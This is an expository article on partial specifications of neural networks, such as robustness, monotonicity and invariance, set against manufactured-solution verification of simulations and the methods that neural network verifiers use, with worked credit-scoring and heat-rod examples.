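# Local robustness, monotonicity and invariance as partial specifications of neural networks

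## What is a partial specification of a neural network?

A partial specification of a neural network states something the intended function must do without fully describing that function. Local robustness, monotonicity and invariance are partial specifications that engineers try to prove, test or build in. For example, a photograph of a dog should keep its label when a few pixels change, and a credit score should not fall because the applicant earns more. By contrast, a programmer can write a full specification for a sorting routine.

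Once training ends, an ordinary feed-forward network is a fixed function. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines such a network as a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns max(0, *z*). A classifier produces one number per class and picks the class with the largest one.

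A specification is a pair of conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. In the notation of Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, a network *N* satisfies the pair (Φ, Ψ) when

$$\forall x:\ \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(N(x)).$$

An input that meets Φ but whose output violates Ψ is a counterexample. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that every input meeting Φ has an output meeting Ψ, or to find a counterexample.

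### Sorting numbers and recognising dogs

Bollig writes the full specification of sorting as a single formula. For a network that takes *m* numbers and returns *m* numbers, with $S_m$ the set of all reorderings, it is

$$N(x)=y \ \Rightarrow\ \bigwedge_{i<j} y_i \le y_j \ \wedge \bigvee_{\pi\in S_m}\bigwedge_{i} x_i = y_{\pi(i)}.$$

A full specification of sorting requires that the outputs ascend and that they are the inputs in some order. It is full because exactly one output meets both conditions for any admissible input. Each condition alone is a partial specification, because the intended function satisfies it but so do other functions. A program that always returns 0, 0, 0 satisfies the first condition, and a program that returns its input list unchanged satisfies the second. Partial specifications can therefore combine into a full one, as these two do.

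Bollig also gives two tiny networks of identical shape. One computes the maximum of two numbers exactly. The other has different weights and returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). Someone who knows the full specification, "return the maximum", can see that 3.049 should be 3. Even without it, knowing only that the output should never fall when an input rises is enough to detect an error, because raising the first input of (4, 9) to 5 lowers the output from 9.026 to 9.021. Monotonicity is a necessary condition for computing the maximum, so one violation shows that the network does not compute it. The condition is not sufficient, because a network that computed the minimum or the average would also satisfy it.

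For most tasks that people give to neural networks, they can state only necessary conditions for correct behaviour. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice of proving that a program computes exactly the right mathematical function to Alan Turing's 1949 proof for a factorial routine. He considers this unrealistic for deep learning because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi. Bollig adds that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Guy Katz, who ran a project on this gap, call it "the problem of the missing spec" in their summary on an Imperial College London page.

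For photographs, people have an oracle, meaning any way to tell whether an output is correct. A human labeller is an oracle but judges one photograph at a time, so labelling ten thousand photographs does not determine the correct label for the next one. A trusted program can also be an oracle. Bollig and Albarghouthi both write out the requirement that a small network give the same class as a larger one, which is a full specification for anyone who accepts the larger network as the standard. Albarghouthi doubts that this requirement would hold on every input, since most combinations of pixels are noise.

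So researchers specify individual properties instead. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that the field concentrates on local robustness because specifying the whole function for images and text is often impractical or impossible, while local robustness is still well defined. Choosing the properties is also hard. Albarghouthi lists brightness, contrast, rotation, photo filters and white balance as changes that should not affect a classification, and the list could be extended indefinitely. He is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

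### Four properties on one credit network

Suppose a lender scores couples. The inputs are the two partners' incomes, *a* and *b*, and their joint debt *d*, each in tens of thousands of dollars and each between 0 and 10. A network with two ReLU neurons computes

$$s(a,b,d) = \max(0,\ a+b-d) - \max(0,\ d-4),$$

and the lender approves the loan when *s* is at least 3. Write *D* for that decision. A couple with incomes 4 and 3 and debt 2 scores 5, and the lender approves.

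**Local robustness** holds at an input *x* when the decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of it:

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ D(x')=D(x).$$

The distance ε is the perturbation radius, and its meaning depends on the norm, which here is the largest change in any single input. At (4, 3, 2) with ε = 0.5, the least favourable couple has incomes 3.5 and 2.5 and debt 2.5. It scores 3.5, so the decision doesn't change and the network is robust there. With ε = 1, the least favourable inputs are (3, 2, 3), the score is 2, and the lender refuses. Checking one corner of the input region is enough only because this score moves in a single direction with each input, and larger networks can seldom be checked this way.

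**Monotonicity** in income means that raising one partner's income, with the other inputs fixed, never lowers the score:

$$a' \ge a \ \Rightarrow\ s(a',b,d)\ge s(a,b,d).$$

The example network has this property, and the reverse property for debt. The condition "with the other inputs fixed" matters. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) formalises monotonicity over pairs of inputs, but the printed formula constrains only the monotonic feature and lets the others differ. Taken literally, it would require any two couples with equal *a* to get the same score, whatever their debts, because the inequality would apply in both directions. This is presumably a slip, but it shows how easily a formula can state a different property from the one intended.

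**Invariance** means that the output stays the same under a transformation of the input. Here the transformation is swapping the partners: *s*(*a*, *b*, *d*) = *s*(*b*, *a*, *d*). Bollig's fairness property is similar. If the lender added gender as an input, the property would require two couples who differed only in gender to receive the same decision.

**Equivariance** means that when the input is transformed, the output transforms in a matching way. Suppose the lender also sets a card limit for each partner, $L(a,b,d) = (\max(0, a-d/2),\ \max(0, b-d/2))$. Swapping the partners then swaps the limits. For example, the couple (4, 3, 2) gets limits of 3 and 2, and the couple (3, 4, 2) gets 2 and 3.

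### Local and global properties

Robustness at (4, 3, 2) is a local property because it concerns the region around one known input. Monotonicity and invariance, as written above, are global and cover every couple the lender could meet. Boetius and Leue point out that the two kinds differ in what counts as a counterexample. For the local property, the decision at the reference point is already known, so a single run of the network on a nearby couple can expose a violation. Exposing a violation of the global properties takes at least two runs. For example, a score of 3.1 can show a violation of monotonicity only when compared with another score, such as that of a poorer couple with the same debt. Computer scientists use the term hyperproperties for properties that relate several runs of one program.

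Alberti and colleagues describe the standard file format of the verifiers' annual competition as limited to linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network, so it cannot directly express a comparison between a network's outputs on two inputs. Boetius and Leue get around this limit by building the comparison into a larger network. A small hand-made network takes two arbitrary inputs and puts their values for the feature in question in order, two copies of the original network run on the results, and another small network subtracts the two scores. An ordinary verifier then only has to show that this difference never has the wrong sign.

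Global robustness would require any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same decision. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that, on real-valued features, no classifier that ever gives two different answers meets this requirement, however small ε is. For example, the lender approves the couple (4, 3, 2) and refuses (2, 1, 3). Moving from the first to the second in four equal steps changes no input by more than 0.5 per step. The score is 3.75 after one step and 2.5 after two, so these two neighbouring couples get different decisions. With smaller steps, the decision would still change between two neighbours, but possibly elsewhere on the path.

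They go on to call certification of robustness futile. That is right for a guarantee around every input but too strong for weaker guarantees. The walk also requires every intermediate point to be an admissible input, but the points between a photograph of a dog and one of a cat include blurred mixtures that nobody needs to classify. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that avoids the problem by bounding the change in output instead of requiring the same decision: inputs within ε of each other may differ in score by at most δ. The credit network meets this definition for ε = 0.5 and δ = 2, although the decision still flips for couples near the threshold.

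### The constant function

A network that returns the score 5 for every couple approves everyone. Its decision never changes, so it is robust around every point for every ε. It is monotone because raising an income never lowers the score, and invariant because swapping the partners leaves the score unchanged. If it also gives both partners the same constant card limit, it is equivariant. Unequal constants would fail because swapping the partners would not swap the limits. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the same example, a classifier that answers 1 for all inputs, and calls such a model useless because it has no predictive power.

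If a set of properties holds for the constant function, no statement that is false for the constant function can follow from it. Robustness, monotonicity and invariance all hold for the constant function, but "refuses most couples who would default" does not, so no verifier can derive that statement from them. Proving the properties at more points or at larger radii does not help. If anything it hurts, since Izza and Marques-Silva showed that only constant functions are robust everywhere.

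Albarghouthi mentions strengthening monotonicity to a strict inequality, so that more income must raise the score, which rules out a constant score. But the score *a* + *b*, which ignores debt, still satisfies the properties. If debt must also strictly lower the score, *a* + *b* − 0.001*d* satisfies them while giving debt almost no weight. Even with the right formula for the score, the lender could set the threshold at 3 or at 15 without violating any of the properties.

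### Adding the right answers

In the definition of local robustness above, the reference decision *D*(*x*) comes from the network itself. Ren and colleagues define it the same way, with the label that the network assigns to the unperturbed input. A network that mistakes a particular dog for a cat can be perfectly robust in its mistake. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates three requirements that writers often run together. With *h* for the network's answer, *c* for the true class and *x′* for the perturbed input, they are:

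| Liu's name | Requirement | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*) | the network alone |
| Corrupted-instance | *h*(*x′*) = *c*(*x*) | the true class of the original input |
| Error-region | *h*(*x′*) = *c*(*x′*) | the true class of every perturbed input |

Suppose half of all couples would repay their loans. A network that approves everyone scores 100% on prediction-change robustness but only 50% on the corrupted-instance measure, which detects its errors because it uses the correct label. Two labelled couples with different outcomes are enough to rule out every network that gives all couples the same answer.

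Local robustness constrains a network only near the chosen points, which can be a tiny fraction of the input space. Suppose borrower (4, 3, 2) repaid and borrower (2, 1, 3) defaulted, and we require the right decision at all points within 0.5 of either one in every coordinate. The credit network passes both tests, but each test covers only a cube of side 1 in an input space of volume 1,000. With twenty inputs on the same scale, one cube would cover a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of the space, and the cubes around a million labelled examples would cover at most 10⁻¹⁴.

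Albarghouthi cites a theorem that networks of ReLU neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. So if a continuous score stays well above the threshold on the cubes of couples who repaid and well below it on the cubes of couples who defaulted, some network approximates that score closely enough to pass every test, whatever the score is elsewhere.

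The label can also be wrong inside a cube, because the robustness requirement gives every neighbour the same outcome as the centre, and some neighbours may belong to the other class. Liu calls a perturbation "relevant" when it changes the true class. If the radius is large enough to include a relevant perturbation, a perfect lender would violate the requirement, so it is no longer even a necessary condition. Liu's error-region requirement avoids this problem, but it needs the true class at every point. That is a full specification, which Liu notes is usually unavailable.

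### How many functions remain?

In a simplified version of the lender's problem, each of a couple's two incomes and their debt is either "low" or "high". This gives eight kinds of couple. A decision rule approves or refuses each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

| Requirement | Rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| None | 256 |
| Swapping the partners changes nothing | 64 |
| More income never hurts, more debt never helps | 20 |
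| Invariance and monotonicity together | 10 |
| The same, with the best-placed couple approved and the worst-placed refused | 8 |
| Same decision after any change in one input, for every couple | 2 |

The two rules in the last row are "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". Of the eight in the row above, one refuses only couples with two low incomes and high debt, and another approves only couples with two high incomes and low debt. Neither has any particular robustness. Both meet every requirement in their row, yet they would produce very different sets of loans.

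Combining properties leaves fewer functions. Monotonicity alone leaves 20 rules and invariance alone leaves 64, but together they leave 10. Each further known answer then determines others. For example, if a couple with one high income and high debt is approved, every couple with at least one high income must be approved too. With real-valued inputs, infinitely many functions remain, and how far they can disagree on the inputs that will actually occur matters as much as their number. For any set of properties, whether proved, tested or built in, the questions are therefore how many functions remain and how much they can differ from the intended one.

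## What does correctness against equations give a simulation?

A simulation usually has far less freedom than the lender's network. Here, a simulation means a program that approximately solves differential equations, such as those for heat flow or air flow. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution once the equations, the shape of the object and the conditions at its edges are fixed. The equations then fully specify the right answer for every admissible case, including those nobody has computed.

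The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that the program works with a discrete version of the equations, so its output only approximates the exact solution. Correctness for a simulation therefore has to mean that the approximation improves at a predictable rate as the grid becomes finer.

### Verification and validation

Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* describes verification as solving the chosen equations correctly and validation as choosing the correct equations. Verification has two parts. In code verification, engineers look for mistakes in the program and its algorithm, and in solution verification, they estimate the numerical error of one particular run.

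Take a metal rod of length 1, with a heater that supplies heat *q*(*x*) at each point *x*. In suitable units its steady temperature *u* satisfies

$$k\,u''(x) + q(x) = 0,$$

where *k* is the conductivity, here equal to 1, and the temperatures at the two ends are given. A program divides the rod into cells of width *h* and replaces the second derivative at each grid point by

$$\frac{u(x+h)-2u(x)+u(x-h)}{h^2}.$$

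Code verification checks that the program does this without mistakes. Solution verification estimates how far the temperatures computed with, say, ten cells are from the exact ones. Validation compares the computed temperatures with those of a real rod. If the real rod also loses heat through its sides, the equation lacks a term, and even a flawless program will predict temperatures that are too high.

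### Choosing the answer first

Complicated equations have few known exact solutions to check the program's output against, and these often test only part of the program. Roy's example is the flow between two parallel plates, one of which moves. The fluid's velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero, and a program with a badly wrong friction term could still get this flow right.

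The method of manufactured solutions gets around the shortage by working backwards. The engineer picks a solution and then constructs the problem that it solves. Roy gives six steps, which for the rod are:

1. Choose the equation: *k u″* + *q* = 0 with *k* = 1.
2. Choose a solution: *u* = 16*x*⁴, which is 0 at one end and 16 at the other.
3. Derive the source term. Since *u″* = 192*x*², the heater must supply *q* = −192*x*².
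4. Run the program with this source and these end temperatures on several grids.
5. Measure the error on each grid, here the largest difference from 16*x*⁴ at any grid point.
6. Compare the rate at which the error falls with the rate that theory predicts.

The negative sign in step 3 means that the rod needs cooling, which gets stronger towards one end. It doesn't matter that nobody would build such a rod, because verification concerns only the mathematics. If the equations have no heater term, the engineer adds a source term to the program for the test.

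The predicted rate comes from a Taylor expansion. For a smooth function, the difference formula above equals

$$u''(x) + \frac{h^2}{12}\,u''''(x) + \text{smaller terms},$$

so the leading error is proportional to *h*². The power of *h* is the formal order of accuracy, which here is 2. The observed order comes from the errors on two grids whose spacings differ by a factor *r*:

$$p = \frac{\ln(E_{\text{coarse}}/E_{\text{fine}})}{\ln r}.$$

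With *h* = 0.1 the rod program's largest error is 0.040, and with *h* = 0.05 it is 0.010. Halving the spacing cuts the error by a factor of four, so *p* = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, and the program passes.

Suppose the program contains one of two mistakes. In the first version, an indexing error gives each grid point the heater value of its right-hand neighbour. In the second, someone has mistyped the conductivity as 1.01.

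| Grid spacing *h* | Correct program: error (order) | Heater value from the neighbour: error (order) | Conductivity typed as 1.01: error (order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 2.65 | 0.113 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 (2.00) | 1.28 (1.05) | 0.084 (0.42) |
| 0.025 | 0.0025 (2.00) | 0.63 (1.02) | 0.077 (0.12) |

The indexing slip lowers the order to about 1, so the program still converges to the right answer, but too slowly. With the wrong conductivity, the order falls towards zero because the program converges to the solution of a different equation, and its error never drops below about 0.075. An engineer looking at a plot would probably miss an error that small, which is half a percent of the highest temperature on the rod. This is why Roy ranks the order test above an expert's judgement of the output and above checks that the error is small or that it merely shrinks.

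Whether the test catches an error depends on the chosen solution. If the engineer had picked the straight line *u* = 16*x*, the program with the wrong conductivity would have passed, because the conductivity multiplies a second derivative that is zero everywhere. Roy therefore recommends smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, none of whose derivatives is zero everywhere, and advises against letting one term of the equations be much larger than the others.

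In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) applied the method to two air flow programs, Premo and Wind. They built the density, velocity and pressure from sines and cosines, derived the source terms with algebra software and ran a frictionless flow on five grids, from 9×9 to 129×129 points. The errors fell by a factor of four at each refinement. For the flow with friction, they set the viscosity unrealistically high because at a realistic value a mistake in the friction terms would have shown up only on extremely fine grids.

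The method also caught real mistakes. In one case, setting an optional feature to zero removed a correction term needed for second-order accuracy, so the program dropped to first order. In another, someone had accidentally switched on terms for a rotating frame, and the errors stopped falling in an orderly way.

### From one test to cases nobody has run

Suppose the rod program has passed, and an engineer now wants temperatures for a heater pattern that nobody has tried. A standard theorem of numerical analysis covers the difference formula: for any smooth *q*, and ignoring rounding, the error is at most

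$$\frac{h^2}{96}\,\max_x |q''(x)|.$$

For *q* = 100 sin(π*x*) and *h* = 0.05 this gives 0.026. The theorem is only about the formula, but the manufactured solution gives evidence that the engineer's program implements that formula. Since the program uses the same lines of code for every heater pattern, a wrong coefficient or index would have caused errors in the test case too.

For the rod, the equation determines the right answer for every heater, the theorem limits how far the formula can differ from that answer, and one well-chosen test is strong evidence that the program follows the formula. No property of the credit network covered as much. Robustness at (4, 3, 2), for example, constrained the lender's decision only within one small cube.

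Passing such a test is still evidence and not a proof. Roache's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2002) credits the method with a "theorem-like quality", while Roy doubts that anyone will produce a formal proof that a whole simulation code is correct. If part of a program runs only when the heater exceeds some value, a test below that value will never reach it. Roy and colleagues report that their own tests did not cover uneven grids, changes over time, or viscosity that varies from place to place. The method also cannot expose mistakes that make a program slow or unstable without changing its solutions. In 2004 Roy still considered shock waves and other non-smooth solutions an open research problem.

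In their Sandia report *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), Salari and Knupp used blind tests to find out which coding mistakes the method exposes. They concluded that it can find any mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Roy and colleagues go further and hold that code verification, if done properly, needs to be done only once for a given set of options unless the code changes. They acknowledge a rival view, that code verification keeps collecting evidence and never quite finishes. The case of the hidden branch favours the rival view, at least for programs with many options.

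Solution verification, by contrast, has to be repeated for every substantially new run, usually without a known answer. The engineer can estimate the exact value from the trend across grids, a technique called Richardson extrapolation. In the example above, the program computes midpoint temperatures of 1.04, 1.01 and 1.0025 on the three grids. The successive differences are 0.03 and 0.0075, and their ratio of four indicates second-order convergence without reference to the true solution. For a second-order method, the extrapolated value is the finer result plus a third of the last change. The first two grids give 1.01 − 0.01 = 1.00, which matches the true value, 16 × 0.5⁴ = 1. The estimate works well here because the problem is smooth and the grids are fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. Roy warns that such estimates become much less reliable with discontinuities or complicated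 geometry.

### Tuned parameters and closure terms

The rod has one equation and one constant. A climate model has to represent clouds smaller than its grid cells, so modellers replace the cloud physics with a simpler formula for its average effect, called a closure term or parametrisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this formula can contain parameters with no direct physical meaning, which modellers set partly on grounds outside both theory and mathematics. If they have tuned the formula for cells of one size, refining the grid changes the equations along with the error, so the order test no longer measures convergence to the solution of one fixed set of equations.

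Sometimes there is no single set of equations to check a simulation against. In *Epistemology of Modeling and Simulation*, Tolk, Diallo and colleagues (2013) discuss the philosopher Eric Winsberg's example of scientists simulating a crack spreading through a solid. The scientists use quantum mechanics at the tip of the crack, molecular dynamics around it and continuum mechanics for the rest of the material. The three theories are inconsistent, so the scientists join the regions with a rule of thumb for exchanging energy, which Winsberg calls a handshake. Tolk and colleagues doubt that the combined model can be called valid when no theory supports the handshake. Verification has the same problem, because there is no combined theory whose solution the program should approach.

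Jebeile and Ardourel's *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* sets out and disputes a general conclusion of Winsberg's. He argues that modellers of complex nonlinear systems can rarely show mathematically that their output is close to the solution of the original equations. Instead, they show that the model and the numerical method together give results good enough for their purpose, partly by comparing them with observations. Verification therefore relies on evidence from validation, and the results are, in his words, "sanctioned all at once". On this view, modellers can't tell whether a mismatch with the data comes from the physics or the numerics, and a match may only mean that the errors cancelled.

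The rod shows how this could happen. Suppose the true conductivity is 1 and a thermometer at the midpoint reads 1.00, but the program gives 1.04 on the coarse grid. An engineer who attributes the discrepancy to the conductivity lowers it to 0.994, and the program now matches the thermometer. On the next, finer grid, with the same conductivity, the program gives 0.97. The tuned conductivity was compensating for a numerical error on the coarse grid, so the finer grid makes the prediction worse.

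The philosopher Johannes Lenhard argues that tuning makes the separation impossible, not just difficult. A model without parameter values makes no predictions, so the values are part of the model. Modellers have to choose them before verification can begin, and they do so by looking at how well the model fits.

Jebeile and Ardourel accept the back-and-forth but not the conclusion. They reply that once the values are set, modellers can verify and validate again, with separate arguments for each. This seems right for the rod. With the conductivity fixed at 0.994, modellers can test the program on *k u″* + *q* = 0 using a manufactured solution, and refining the grid reveals that the match with the thermometer was an accident. The reply is weaker for a climate model that needs too much computing time to run on a much finer grid, or whose closure formula holds only for one cell size.

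The philosopher Margaret Morrison objects that Winsberg exaggerates how weak the mathematics is. She argues that past failures do not make numerical methods inherently unsound, and she points to manufactured solutions as a developed technique for finding mistakes. Jebeile and Ardourel add conditions that mathematicians can prove in advance. A scheme is consistent if its discrete equations approach the original ones as the grid is refined, and stable if its computed values stay bounded. For linear difference schemes on well-posed problems, together they guarantee convergence. The restriction to linear schemes matters because Winsberg's complaint is about nonlinear models.

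Jebeile and Ardourel's own contribution is to point to formal methods, meaning logical proofs about programs. Their main case is ADCIRC, an ocean model that predicts hurricane storm surges. Baugh and Altuntas used Alloy, an automated logic tool, to check the triangular mesh on which the model computes. They showed, for example, that no single corner point holds two parts of the mesh together, and they analysed the rule for changing a triangle from dry to wet. Jebeile and Ardourel take this as a sign that formal methods work for complex nonlinear models. However, Alloy checked properties of the mesh and of particular rules, for all cases up to a size the user sets. In the terms used for neural networks, these are partial specifications, and a program could meet them and still solve the flow equations badly.

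Jebeile and Ardourel also cite a survey by Padilla and colleagues of 283 people who work with simulations. About 21% used formal methods for verification, and about 36% relied on systematic trial and error. Jebeile and Ardourel grant that Winsberg's description fits a wide range of models, but not all, and that the degree of entanglement depends on the field. The answer for a given simulation seems to depend on how much tuning was needed to get from the established equations to the program, and on whether there is enough computing power to refine the grid.

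### When the program is learned

A neural network can replace a simulation that takes a lot of computation. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, give the example of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. He et al. ran a conventional ice-flow program many times and trained a network to map the ice's thickness and its friction with the ground to the speed of the ice. Such a network is a surrogate model, a learned approximation that takes less computation than the simulation. Unlike the dog classifier, it has a right answer for every admissible input, because the equations determine the speed for each thickness and friction. The conventional program can compute that speed approximately.

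Code verification nevertheless transfers badly to neural networks, and Jakeman and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that most neural networks have no known convergence rate. In the rod example, the theoretical convergence order was 2, so the error had to fall by a factor of four, and an observed order of 1.05 failed the test. An engineer who doubles a network's training data and sees the error fall by 20% usually has no theoretical rate to compare that with.

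Refinement is also harder to define for a network. Halving *h* refines the rod simulation, but nobody has a general rule for how a network's width and depth should grow with its data. Training is also a non-convex optimisation, so it can settle at a solution that is not the best available, and the error then often stops falling however much data or capacity the engineer adds. In the rod simulation, an error that stopped falling indicated a mistake such as the mistyped conductivity, but with a network it may come from a coding mistake, too small a network or an unlucky training run, and the engineer cannot tell which from the error curve alone.

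Convergence theory does exist for some learned models. Jakeman and colleagues name polynomial expansions, Gaussian processes and certain methods for learning operators. Fitting a polynomial, for example, leaves practically no optimisation error, since the computer finds the best coefficients to machine precision.

For the rest they recommend a substitute made of sensitivity tests:

- Start with simple manufactured problems, and measure the error on data that played no part in training.
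- Train on several different samples of data and report how much the error varies.
- Change the random seed and the starting weights, to see how much depends on luck in training.
- Generate data from a randomly chosen model of the same type, train on it, and compare the result with the model that produced the data.

The last test comes closest to a manufactured solution. The architecture can represent the right answer exactly, so a large error must come from the data, the training or the code. The paper also recommends running convergence tests even where there is no theory to compare with. If the error halves each time the data quadruples, as it would for random sampling, this at least suggests that more data will help.

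Jakeman and colleagues report that solution verification currently consists of measuring a trained model's error on held-out test data. They call this insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. Where a full study takes too many resources, they advise focusing on the exact model size and amount of data intended for use, and testing on benchmark problems close to the real application.

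*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) classifies the comparison between a learned surrogate and a solver as validation, not as verification of the surrogate's numerics. The label matters less than the kind of evidence the comparison provides, which is a check against the solver's answer for one input at a time. If a glacier surrogate matches the solver on a thousand test cases, the engineer learns its typical error on inputs like those. For a thickness and friction unlike any of them, the equations still determine the right speed, but without a convergence theory the engineer has no bound on the network's error.

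## What do neural network verifiers prove, and over which inputs?

Comparing a learned surrogate with a solver checks one input at a time. Once someone has specified a property and a region of inputs, a verifier can prove in one run that the property holds for every input in the region, even if there are infinitely many. Such a proof is a deductive certificate.

Most verifiers compute guaranteed but overly pessimistic bounds on the network's output, then split the problem into smaller cases until the bounds are tight enough.

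### A proof for two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

Suppose the network chooses class A when *y* is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), the neurons give 1.5 and 0.5, so *y* = 1 and the network chooses A. Local robustness with radius 0.3 requires *y* to stay positive whenever *x*₁ is between 0.7 and 1.3 and *x*₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

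An engineer might start by looking for a counterexample. Lowering *x*₂ lowers *y*, and the lowest permitted *x*₂ gives *y* = 0.4 at (1, 0.2). The network still assigns class A there, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, because infinitely many other inputs remain unchecked.

Interval bounds carry ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In this region *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1. So *h*₁ is at least 0.9, *h*₂ is at most 1.1, and *y* is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. This bound is correct but doesn't settle the question. It doesn't give a counterexample either, since *h*₁ = 0.9 needs *x*₁ = 0.7 while *h*₂ = 1.1 needs *x*₁ = 1.3.

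The proof goes through if we split on whether *h*₂ is active, meaning that the number entering it is positive:

- If *h*₂ is active, it equals *x*₁ − *x*₂. Then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If *h*₂ is inactive, it equals 0. Then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9.

Every input in the region falls under one of these cases, so *y* is at least 0.4 throughout and the network is robust there. The bound is exact because *y* equals 0.4 at (1, 0.2). *h*₁ needs no split because the number entering it is positive everywhere in the region.

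### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Every neuron that could be either active or inactive within the region doubles the number of cases. Researchers call such neurons unstable. Linear relaxation avoids some of the splitting by trapping each unstable neuron between straight lines. If the number *z* entering the neuron lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

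For *h*₂ the limits are −0.1 and 1.1, so *h*₂ is at most 0.917(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.092. Subtracting this from *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives

$$y\ \ge\ 0.083\,x_1+1.917\,x_2-0.092.$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.35, at the corner (0.7, 0.2). Linear relaxation therefore proves robustness without any split, because it keeps track of how both neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has a bound in terms of the inputs alone.

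At larger radii the methods come apart. The table gives the lower bound on *y* that each one proves.

| Radius | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Splitting on *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 |

For this input, intervals can prove robustness at radii below 0.25, relaxation below about 0.42, and splitting below 0.5, which is the true limit. At radius 0.45 the network is therefore robust but only splitting proves it, so an inconclusive answer from intervals or relaxation would be due to the limits of the method. At 0.6 the network isn't robust, since (1, −0.1) gives *y* = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

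### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases and bounds each case separately. It discards cases whose bound is enough to prove the property, splits the others again, and stops early if it finds a real counterexample.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving the ranges of *x*₁ and *x*₂ at radius 0.3 gives four smaller boxes, and plain interval arithmetic is then enough to prove that *y* is at least 0.1 in each. Halving five inputs makes only 32 boxes, but halving each of an image's 784 pixels makes 2⁷⁸⁴, so splitting every input is practical only when there are few. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier PyRAT, which splits inputs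 on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

A verifier is complete if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Splitting neurons achieves this for ReLU networks. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the output is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. But the number of cases can reach 2ᵏ for *k* unstable neurons. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons each, so there could be up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier that stops after linear relaxation is much faster but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "unknown".

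### Why the exact problem is NP-hard

Better splitting is unlikely to remove this growth in every case, because verification includes the hard logic problem 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*". A small ReLU network can encode any such list.

Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron max(0, *r* − *p* − *q*) then outputs 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such neuron per clause, let the first output be 1 minus their sum, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs are real numbers, so the network also has to rule out values such as 0.5. For each variable, the expression

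$$\max(0,p)-2\max(0,\,p-0.5)$$

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the second output be the sum of these expressions. The clauses are satisfiable exactly when some input between 0 and 1 makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a verifier that was always fast could be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that can do that, and most computer scientists think none exists.

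NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances can be easy. Edoardo Manino contributed a benchmark of 100 networks of this kind to the competition, each encoding a formula with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were satisfiable. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven tools solved all 100 instances, while the weakest solved 10.

### What the competition asks

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

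In 2025 there were 25 scored benchmarks. Their networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (VGGNet-16, an image classifier), and most had between a few thousand and a few million. The following count groups the benchmarks by the property to be checked.

| What the benchmark asks for | Benchmarks in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Local robustness: small changes to an image, sentence or camera position keep the answer | 10 |
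| A mixture that includes monotonicity | 2 |
| Outputs within a range or limit | 4 |
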